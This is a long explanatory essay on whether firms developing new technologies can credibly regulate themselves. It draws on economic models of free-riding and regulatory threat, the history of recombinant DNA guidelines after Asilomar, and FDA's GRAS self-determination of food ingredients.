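# Can firms developing transformative technologies credibly regulate themselves?

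## What self-regulation is and why promises may not be believed

Companies regulate themselves when they write, monitor or enforce rules on their own safety or conduct, alone or through an industry body. The practice is at least as old as the medieval guilds, which set quality standards for their members' goods. It is common wherever a technology is new, because the people building it usually understand its dangers before legislators do. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, seed companies and makers of synthetic DNA have policed themselves to some degree, as have developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

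Such rules are promises, and the people exposed to the risk have to decide how far to believe them. A promise is credible when outsiders have reason to believe it, because they would notice a breach and breaking the promise would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Even a sincere promise can fail this test, since a chief executive may mean every line of a safety policy and still be unable to bind a successor, or herself in a year when a competitor is ahead.

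### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

*Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study by the OECD's consumer-policy committee, distinguishes between developing rules, monitoring compliance and enforcing the rules. An industry may do all three itself or share them with government. Sorting arrangements by who does each task gives a rough scale, from one company's own policy to a state licence.

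| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who monitors | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company, sometimes with an outside auditor | The company |
| Industry code | A trade association or similar body | Members, the association or an auditor | The association, at most by expulsion |
| Co-regulation | Industry, often with a public authority's approval | Industry, under public supervision | Industry, with the authority in reserve |
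| Required self-regulation | Each company, because a law obliges it to | The company and a regulator | The regulator |
| Disclosure law | The legislature decides what companies must publish; companies decide how to behave | The regulator and anyone who reads the disclosures | The regulator, for missing or false statements |
| Licensing | A public authority | The authority's inspectors | The authority, which can refuse or withdraw permission |

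Real schemes can involve both industry and the state. *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reserves the term self-regulation for schemes that industry runs without formal oversight and, usually, without an explicit legal backstop. Under co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. The paper classes the Internet Watch Foundation, a British industry body that handles reports of child abuse images online, as self-regulation, even though the police enforce the law on the images themselves.

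Legal scholars call required self-regulation "meta-regulation" or "management-based regulation." *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese 2020) describes it as a deliberate effort to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply at each level. The framework belongs in the top row of the table if the company adopts it voluntarily and in the fourth row if a statute requires it.

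Two other terms apply to more than one row. Light-touch oversight is government supervision that relies on guidance, voluntary consultation or a company's own certificate of compliance instead of approval and inspection. A third-party audit is a check of a company's conduct by an outside body, which the company may or may not choose and pay.

Even codes in the same row can differ greatly. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash ranked the environmental codes of US trade associations by trustworthiness. At the lowest level, members only had to declare their commitment. Higher levels also required them to establish a policy, set targets, submit to an audit and, at the top, publish their results. The textile makers' code called on members to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, while the chemical distributors' code required members to stop doing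 business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. Both codes were voluntary, but somebody might notice if a member broke the second.

Arrangements also change over time. According to the OECD, the American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and the US consumer-safety regulator made a later version mandatory in 2012. Ofcom moved in the other direction when it handed day-to-day enforcement of television advertising standards to an industry body, while keeping a supervisory role.

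### Knowledge, speed and four ways to fail

One argument for leaving rules to industry is that the engineers who run a process know where it goes wrong, and a legislature drafting without them may forbid the wrong thing. Industry can also act sooner. Ofcom valued industry-led schemes for dealing with problems quickly and flexibly, often at lower cost to society than formal regulation, though it conceded that some cost more to run than if the regulator did the work itself. A company can also follow the same rules in every country where it operates, whereas a country's statutes generally apply only within its borders. The International Chamber of Commerce wrote an advertising code for use worldwide, and the OECD thought such schemes useful where governments find it hard to act together.

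The OECD committee listed benefits that self-regulation can bring, but its evidence does not show how often industry delivers them. The committee drew on 23 case studies, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and it left out areas where self-regulation had been ineffective.

Self-regulation most often fails because of free-riding, in which a firm enjoys its industry's good reputation without paying to earn it. Firms are tempted to free-ride because they share a reputation, so one company's accident damages public trust in all of them. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical firms also fell. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared pasture or fishery. A firm that spends nothing on safety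 still benefits from the trust earned by its competitors' spending.

A code can also attract companies for the wrong reasons. Membership reassures customers and helps a firm argue in court that it was not negligent because it followed the industry's usual practice. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from these benefits, and they will join just to get them unless the association screens applicants. Lenox reports that this happened in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, where dirtier firms were generally more likely to be members.

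A careful company has trouble proving that it is careful. Outsiders have few reliable measures of conduct, and one firm's figures mean little without its competitors' for comparison. Lenox adds that a firm publishing detailed data may draw more criticism than one that stays quiet, because it has given activists something to scrutinise. The same problem occurs in ordinary markets. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, notes that where sellers cannot credibly convey quality, buyers will not pay extra for it and poor goods dominate the market. Checking is easier when the harm falls on customers who can describe it than when a laboratory skips a safety test, which no customer survey would uncover. After British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, a government survey of consumers the next year was enough to reveal that the lenders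 were not fully keeping to them, according to the OECD.

Promises may also be hard to believe because a company usually makes them when the precaution is cheap or still hypothetical, and has to pay for it later. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, assume that voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so a firm must find it worthwhile to keep complying after it has signed. Trade association members can resign, as Nash points out, and a company that wrote its own policy can revise it. Lenox describes a more gradual weakening of commitment, in which a firm that already holds the badge has less reason to keep paying for the conduct behind it.

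Even if members follow the rules, the rules may do the public little good. The OECD committee warned of codes weakened to win industry support, and of accreditation schemes that shut out competitors. Government agencies are also often accused of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies. The risk of capture is a reason to design any of the arrangements in the table carefully, but it does not by itself favour industry over the state.

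### A precaution that no firm will buy

A hypothetical industry of six firms can illustrate the free-rider problem with numbers. Each firm can take a precaution that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Because the firms share a reputation, a disaster at any one of them costs each firm $2 billion in lost sales, lawsuits and cancelled projects.

One firm's precaution costs it $10 million. The precaution reduces that firm's expected losses by 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million, and the six firms' combined expected losses by $12 million. The industry therefore gains $2 million overall, but the firm that takes the precaution loses $8 million.

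If all six firms take the precaution, each pays $10 million and receives $12 million in benefits, $2 million from each firm's precaution, for a net gain of $2 million. A firm that drops out while the other five continue still gets $10 million worth of protection and pays nothing, so it is $8 million better off than if it had stayed in. Dropping out gives a firm the same $8 million advantage however many of the others take the precaution. So even firms that are neither reckless nor dishonest skip the precaution, though all six would gain if everyone took it.

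A penalty closes the gap if a firm that skips expects it to cost more than $8 million. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $40 million, because 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed $160 million.

Industry bodies can seldom impose penalties of that size. Lenox notes that antitrust law hinders fines and collective boycotts, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave, so the penalty can't exceed the value of membership. If membership is worth $15 million to a firm, expulsion would deter it only if the association caught more than 53% of offenders, a rate few voluntary inspection schemes are likely to reach.

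Some industries avoid this problem. A firm that stood to lose more than $10 billion in a disaster would buy the precaution whatever the others did, because its own expected saving would exceed the price. This fits Nash's observation that codes tend to appear in industries dominated by a few very large firms, which carry much of the collective reputation themselves. Repetition also helps. The example has only one round, but real competitors meet year after year and can retaliate. Lenox collects cases from other scholars' work. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised merchants who broke their commercial code. However, modern companies cannot legally destroy each other's equipment, and ostracism works only if someone catches the cheat.

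The example's largest omission by far is harm to people outside the industry. The $2 billion is what a disaster costs each firm. Suppose it also does $50 billion of damage to neighbours, customers and bystanders who are never fully compensated. Cutting the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand is then worth $50 million to them and $62 million to everyone together. A precaution that did this for $40 million would be well worth it to society. But six firms would reject it even if they agreed perfectly, had no free-riders and inspected each other flawlessly, because it would save them only $12 million between them. An industry that polices its members well will reach the level of safety that suits the industry, which can be far too low when most of the damage falls on others.

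Bankruptcy widens the shortfall because a firm with assets of $500 million cannot lose $2 billion. Its own expected saving from the precaution is therefore at most $500,000. The decision also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably for a new technology. If the managers believe that the precaution cuts the risk by one in ten thousand, they will estimate the industry's saving at $1.2 million and see no reason to act, even jointly.

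### The threat of a law

Political pressure can make a company take outsiders' losses into account. A regulatory threat is the prospect that government will impose binding rules if companies do not restrain themselves, and it motivates much of the conduct that companies call voluntary. Ofcom found that industries had set up most self-regulatory schemes at least partly because they perceived a threat of statutory regulation.

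The standard economic account comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers must organise and lobby to get a law passed, and they do so only if they expect to gain enough from it. Firms can therefore prevent regulation by restraining themselves until the remaining gain no longer justifies the effort. They also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The proxy is loose, since conservationists also boycott and sue, but the result is consistent with the theory.

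Simple arithmetic conveys the logic. Take a law that would cost a firm $20 million and has a 50% chance of passing, and assume that voluntary action would prevent it for certain. The expected cost of waiting is $10 million, so the firm will pay up to $10 million to act first. If the law has only a 10% chance, the firm will pay no more than $2 million. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, state the limit in general form. A firm accepts an agreement with the regulator only if

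cost of the agreement ≤ *p* × cost of the law + (1 − *p*) × cost of what the firm already does,

where *p* is the probability that the law passes. For a firm that has so far done nothing, the last term is zero and the $10 million and $2 million follow directly. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, reached the matching conclusion that a likelier law generally brings more voluntary reduction of pollution. With a high enough probability the firm may even do as much as is best for society, though nothing guarantees it.

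The threat of the law can make the precaution from the earlier example worthwhile. If the firm's own decision determined whether the law passed, taking the precaution would save it $2 million in expected accident losses plus *p* × $20 million. The precaution costs $10 million, so the firm would break even at *p* = 40%. At 50% it would save $12 million, but at 10% it would save only $4 million.

But the outcome rarely depends on a single firm, so free-riding returns. Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two identical polluters, each emitting 10 units and earning $100. A regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each would earn $64. If both voluntarily cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one acts, it must cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. In the stable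 outcome, one firm makes the whole cut because it prefers $84 to $64. The regulator meets its target, but the total cost is higher than if both firms had cut equally.

This result is more encouraging than the six-firm example, since the voluntary approach works even though one firm free-rides, but it is fragile. When Dawson and Segerson lower the target to 12 units, a firm acting alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, and the outcome in which neither firm acts becomes as stable as the others. The result also may not carry over to disasters. Emissions add up, so one firm's extra cuts can make up for another's neglect, but care at five laboratories does nothing to contain what escapes from a sixth.

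Scholars disagree about whether the public suffers when companies act early to head off a law. Lyon, who co-wrote the 2000 model, argued in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that this is unlikely. If the industry's measures fall short, citizens can use the political resources they saved to press for more. Fleckinger and Glachant are less confident. In their model, a regulator must work to get a law through the legislature, and works harder the more the law would add. If a firm has already cleaned up a little, the law would add less, so the regulator tries less hard and *p* falls. If the two sides then negotiate a voluntary agreement, the firm bargains under a weaker threat, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing in advance. If legislation is the regulator's only tool, however, early action makes society better off. The harm from early action also disappears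 when the regulator can influence the law's strictness instead of its chance of passing.

Experiments support at least the first step of that argument. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes run by firms. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An industry that wants to avoid a law has good reason to get every company to sign a weak promise, and one company's conspicuous refusal to sign may do more to keep a law possible than any weakness in the promise itself.

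Some companies prefer legal regulation to self-regulation. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, when it volunteered in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. CFCs were earning thin margins by 1988, and DuPont led in developing substitutes. In 1990 governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to phase out CFCs entirely, and according to Lyon, DuPont gained more than any of its rivals. DuPont's promise was easy to believe because keeping it was profitable. Lyon thought the environmental benefit probably outweighed any loss of competition in this case, but he saw no assurance that it would in general.

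In the United States, government-sponsored voluntary programmes have tended to appear when there is no threat of legislation. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax early in 1993 and abandoned it by June because of political resistance. Later that year it offered subsidies and a set of voluntary programmes. Lyon worried that an industry that expects a voluntary programme to follow the defeat of a law has more reason to fight the law and less reason to restrain itself in the meantime.

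A regulator can instead keep the threat of a rule in place after companies have made their promises. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large charges that mobile-phone customers sometimes faced. The wireless industry responded by revising its code to provide free usage alerts. According to the OECD, the commission then suspended work on the rule but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply, and it tracked their progress on a public website.

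## Recombinant DNA research under voluntary guidelines

The best-known attempt by scientists to regulate themselves concerned recombinant DNA, a technique first reported in 1972. Researchers cut a gene out of one organism and join it to a carrier, often a small loop of bacterial DNA. They then put the result into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Bacteria can make human insulin this way. Biologists worried that the same method might accidentally produce a bacterium that spread disease.

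Concern about recombinant DNA research began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg intended to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student hoped to grow the result in bacteria. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object that the bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut. Berg dropped the experiment. Two years later, scientists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazard, and the academy appointed Berg to lead a committee.

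In July 1974 the committee published a letter in three leading journals, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes them as giving bacteria a drug resistance that their species lacked, and linking genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

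The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports that the 16 reporters present agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. The participants voted, though not unanimously, to let most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists James Watson among the opponents, along with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose experiments had opened up the field. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted its conclusions as interim rules for federally funded work.

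The purely voluntary phase had therefore lasted about seven months. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation in that time, though the 1974 letter provided no way to look for one. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976, a year after Asilomar, the agreements made there "were losing their hold on the scientists." Partly for this reason, as director of NIH, he issued guidelines that June without first completing an environmental impact statement, even though this exposed NIH to a lawsuit.

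### Two barriers and a grant

The 1976 guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They ruled out some experiments, including the use of DNA from dangerous pathogens, the transfer of genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and the release of modified organisms into the environment. For all other experiments, they called for two barriers in case one failed.

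The physical barrier had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the room. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological barrier was the weakness of the organism, and it had three levels. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to cripple the bacterium or its vector, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and show in laboratory tests that it could barely survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals.

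Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the combinations. These are some of the requirements for putting unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological barrier | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
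| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

A researcher who had purified a fragment to 99% and shown that it contained no harmful genes could drop one level on either scale. The drafters deliberately set the levels high and expected to lower them as evidence came in.

A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and state the precautions. A biosafety committee at the university certified the laboratory, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the scientist's judgement. The national advisory committee settled disputes and examined new vectors, which nobody could use until the NIH director had certified them. The sanction for breaking the guidelines, which were not regulations, was loss of funding rather than fines. By 1980 it applied to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such research,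 even if someone else paid for the experiment. Other federal funders adopted the same rules.

Scientists had drafted these rules, but a public agency issued and enforced them, so from 1976 the arrangement was closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation. The public's role also grew. The advisory committee at first had only scientists, but after a revision in December 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of them knowledgeable about fields such as law, public health or public attitudes. After that revision, every local committee also needed two members from outside the institution.

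### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the NIH guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to halting the research until its risks had been assessed. NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the draft legislation, including its heavy penalties, and scientific societies soon lobbied hard against it. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed. Cook-Deegan attributes the loss of momentum to the lobbying, growing agreement that the danger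 was low, and the first successes in cloning useful genes.

From January 1980, companies could voluntarily register experiments with NIH, have it check the membership of their biosafety committees and get new vectors certified, with some protection for trade secrets. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that 51 companies had registered committees by 1983. Firms also asked permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on culture volumes, because they needed larger volumes to produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon in quantity.

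Johnson wrote that most of industry had decided to comply. That is hard to verify, because registering a committee showed that a company had one but revealed little about what happened in its laboratories. Fear of Congress cannot fully explain compliance, since the main bills had failed before the voluntary scheme opened. Companies had other reasons to cooperate. The patent office could act up to six months sooner for applicants who certified that they followed the guidelines, according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. The Food and Drug Administration, which would have to approve any new medicine, had announced in December 1978 that it intended to propose its own recombinant DNA rules.

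Some companies also faced local law. In 1976 Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council suspended the research while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. It heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted the recommendations as an ordinance in February 1977 and banned P4 research.

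Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that companies reacted differently to local rules. In California, Genentech chose an industrial site in South San Francisco because it feared regulation elsewhere. Cetus moved to Emeryville and stayed when that town passed rules too, hoping nobody would enforce them. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. When it approached Cambridge in 1980, it emerged that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped negotiate a new one, accepting inspections, health monitoring and fees. It resisted only an annual permit review, which might have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it. The neighbouring towns had no rules, and their residents might demand a ban at any moment. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had just abandoned a site in Somerville for that reason.

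Biogen's case resembles DuPont's in one respect, since a company investing in a building may prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable one. The ordinance also made the firm answerable to the city. When a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in June 1982, Biogen's president sampled water from the sewers and took questions from city officials.

### The known breaches

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. Several laboratories were racing to clone it. Ullrich used a vector that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He had heard about the approval through a chain of telephone calls and apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification. But according to Cook-Deegan,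 Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the vector was not certified, and he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified vector that was technically inferior and less safe.

His laboratory directors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach at the end of September. Senate hearings followed, but neither the university nor NIH took further action. Years later, a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that their investigations had failed to uncover. The university was still appealing that ruling when Cook-Deegan wrote. He thinks that news of the breach in the spring of 1977, when the bills in Congress had the most support, might have led to a stricter law. Confidence in the scientists' self-restraint survived that spring partly because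 the public did not know about the breach.

That December NIH withheld recombinant DNA funds from Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, as The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported. An environmental group had asked NIH about his compliance, and officials found no safety agreement from him on file. Thomas had publicly called the dangers of the research imaginary, which made him an obvious person to suspect. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules, but he went five months without the money.

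Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into patients' bone-marrow cells. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering his proposal for over a year when he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy in July 1980. He had assured the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it because he thought it was more likely to work. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished the treatments.

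Rumours among blood researchers reached NIH, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October. Cline resigned as head of his department. NIH put conditions on his grants and withheld $162,283 from one of them. The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982) upheld that penalty. NIH had supported the initial phases of the experiments, which also used non-federal money, and Cline held grants from three of its institutes, so the agency could punish him in a way it could not have punished a company scientist with no grants to lose.

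Ullrich's and Cline's breaches came to light through a journalist and professional gossip. Routine monitoring caught neither, so other breaches may have stayed hidden.

### Why no accident happened

Asilomar's reputation as a success rests largely on the absence of disasters. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot, an NIH official, wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That record could be the result of good containment, but it could also mean that the technique was never very dangerous.

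The evidence favours the second explanation. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. NIH relaxed the rules for many of these studies in January 1980 and exempted work with the strain in July 1981. If containment had been preventing serious harm, problems should have begun to appear as the rules loosened. The rules may still have mattered for the small number of experiments with toxins or pathogens, which NIH continued to restrict.

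A clean safety record is therefore little evidence of whether biologists would have kept burdensome rules in the face of a real danger. Their compliance is more informative, and at universities federal funding explains much of it. A laboratory that depends on federal grants may not survive losing them, and a penalty that large can deter violations even when the chance of detection is small. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, although by then most biologists thought the early fears were exaggerated.

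Funding cannot explain why scientists observed the 1974 pause, because no grant depended on compliance. Loke points to the small size of the field and the wish to avoid regulation by outsiders. The pause was also short, and it applied to everyone at once, so researchers who observed it did not fall behind rivals who did the same. Cook-Deegan suspects that more burdensome or less scientifically sound rules would have led to more breaches, because the rewards for cloning a gene first were so large. The guidelines succeeded in letting research continue while scientists learned how risky it was, and were then revised to reflect the findings.

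### Who chose the question

Baltimore, who helped to organise Asilomar, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that would constrain researchers too much. An essay republished by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, describes this as the conference's real function and criticises the scientists for discussing how to do the research safely but not what it was for. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had similarly argued in an open letter to the participants that such decisions needed public participation. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the lasting legacy of the "near-mythic" meeting is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule.

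The narrow guest list also left out relevant technical expertise. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Their absence made the rules too strict, but the same gap in expertise could have made rules for a more dangerous organism too lax.

Defenders reply that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had been hurt, and gave up time in a fiercely competitive field. Fredrickson called these beginnings "honorable" and thought that uncertainty about risk should prompt the same caution again. An international treaty against biological weapons also covered some of the larger questions. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside this treaty, which came into effect a month after the conference.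 In 1982, the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA for such weapons but decided that the treaty already applied.

The Cambridge board is the best test of whether the scientists' rules served only scientists. Its members had no stake in the research and no prior knowledge of it, yet they endorsed the NIH guidelines with modest additions. Their endorsement is evidence against the charge that the safety rules were a sham, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the agenda, because the board declared the philosophical issues outside its remit. The board did insist that the decision should not rest with "the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

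Historians still disagreed about Asilomar at its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Luis Campos, who led the organising of a commemorative summit, described three rival accounts in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape oversight. According to Scheffler's history, oversight arrived anyway through town halls, which complicates the third account. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, mostly in response to companies. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that the field in 1975 was small enough to keep "under control," whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. He doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again and had come to believe researchers should not make such decisions alone.

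## Foods and ingredients that developers judge safe themselves

US law lets food companies decide for themselves whether many new ingredients are safe enough to sell. NIH could punish university scientists because it paid for their research, but food companies do not depend on federal grants.

The permission comes from an exception in a 1958 law that otherwise requires government approval. The law defines a food additive broadly, as any substance whose intended use makes it part of a food or affects the food's character. A company that wants to use an additive must petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), show a reasonable certainty that the additive will do no harm, and wait for a regulation that sets out the permitted uses. But the definition leaves out any substance that is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, among qualified experts. Their agreement can rest on common use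 in food before 1958, which spared the FDA from having to approve vinegar and spices. It can also rest on scientific evidence, so the exception is open to ingredients that nobody had eaten before.

*Food Safety* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how a company can determine for itself that a substance is safe. The company must conclude that the substance's safety for its intended use is common knowledge among experts. To support this conclusion, it can collect scientific review articles, cite a body such as the National Academies, or convene a panel, whose members may be its own staff or outsiders it pays. It may then treat the substance as exempt from approval. The safety standard is the same as for an approved additive, but the company, rather than the FDA, applies it. The law does not require the company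 to tell anyone about its finding, so the experts whose agreement it claims may never see it.

The FDA used to examine such findings more thoroughly. In the late 1960s new research cast doubt on the safety of cyclamates, sweeteners that the agency had treated as GRAS and later banned, and the president ordered a review of the other substances on its GRAS list. From 1972 companies could ask the FDA to affirm a finding. The agency would publish the request, take comments, review the evidence and issue a regulation. In 1997 it decided that this took too much work and began accepting voluntary notices instead. A company sends in its reasoning, and the FDA replies that it has no questions, that the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for the finding, or that it has stopped its evaluation at the company's request.

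### What the auditors could count

Companies sent the FDA 274 notices between 1998 and 2008. According to GAO, the agency had no questions about 211 of them, found 16 insufficient and stopped evaluating 41 at the company's request, with six still pending. So about one in five completed reviews ended without a letter of no questions. Some of those failures were temporary, since companies resubmitted 22 of the notices, but all the notices contained findings that companies had been willing to show the government.

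Nobody knows how the unreported findings compare with the reported ones. They may be weaker, or they may mostly extend familiar substances to new uses, as they did at one international food company that made about five a year without notifying the FDA. Agency officials told GAO that they were not greatly concerned, because GRAS substances generally pose little risk, but they could not estimate how many findings they had missed. In 1997 the FDA announced random audits of the records behind companies' findings, but it had carried out none by 2010, and it could not have audited findings it did not know about.

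A company that sells ingredients has a commercial reason to send the FDA a notice, since food manufacturers may prefer or require ingredients that the agency has reviewed. This reason doesn't apply to a manufacturer that develops an ingredient for its own products.

GAO made six recommendations and now lists four as implemented. The FDA satisfied the one on conflicts of interest by publishing advice on choosing a panel, without requiring companies to disclose panellists' interests. It satisfied the one on monitoring by issuing guidance on keeping records. The recommendation that every company be required to report its findings is still open, as is one on systematically reconsidering old findings. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the agency had dealt with only a few of GAO's criticisms.

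The auditors had worried about the panels' independence but had no figures. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) provided some by analyzing 451 findings that companies reported voluntarily between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of the safety assessments, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made another 13%. Expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made the remaining 64%. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

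These figures show who made the judgements, but not how often they were wrong. A specialist may serve on many panels simply because they know the subject, and food scientists told GAO that few people are qualified. But the sample included only findings that the FDA had a chance to check. When a manufacturer doesn't report an ingredient to the FDA, the panel it chose may provide the only outside opinion anyone seeks.

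### Engineered crops under the same exception

In 1992 the FDA extended this reasoning to food from genetically engineered plants. The White House had already settled which agencies would oversee biotechnology. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 rested on the view that existing laws were adequate, and that regulators should look at a product's characteristics more than at the technique behind it. For a corn plant engineered to produce its own insecticide, the division of work looks like this:

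| Agency | Its concern | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | Whether the plant could act as a pest and damage other plants | Obtains clearance for field trials and, later, for unrestricted planting |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pesticides, including those that a plant makes | Registers the insecticide and obtains a limit on residues in food, or an exemption from one |
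| FDA | The safety of food and animal feed | Makes sure the food is safe, and may consult the agency first |

Only the last of these steps is optional. For a soybean engineered to produce a healthier oil, it is also the only federal review of whether the food is safe to eat, because there is no pesticide for the environmental agency to assess.

In its 1992 policy statement, the FDA explained why it did not require more of developers. Almost all food contains DNA, so the agency presumed that an inserted gene was generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The gene's product would usually be a protein, fat or carbohydrate similar to those already in food, and the agency presumed that most of these were GRAS too. A developer would need approval for a new additive only if the product differed significantly from familiar substances in structure, function or amount. The developer makes the initial judgement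 about whether it does. The policy did highlight particular dangers, such as the transfer of an allergen from peanuts or a rise in a plant's natural toxins.

Some FDA scientists had objected that genetic engineering carried different risks from conventional breeding. Their memos became public through a lawsuit by the Alliance for Bio-Integrity, a campaign group. In 2000, however, a federal court upheld the policy and left the scientific judgement to the agency's leadership.

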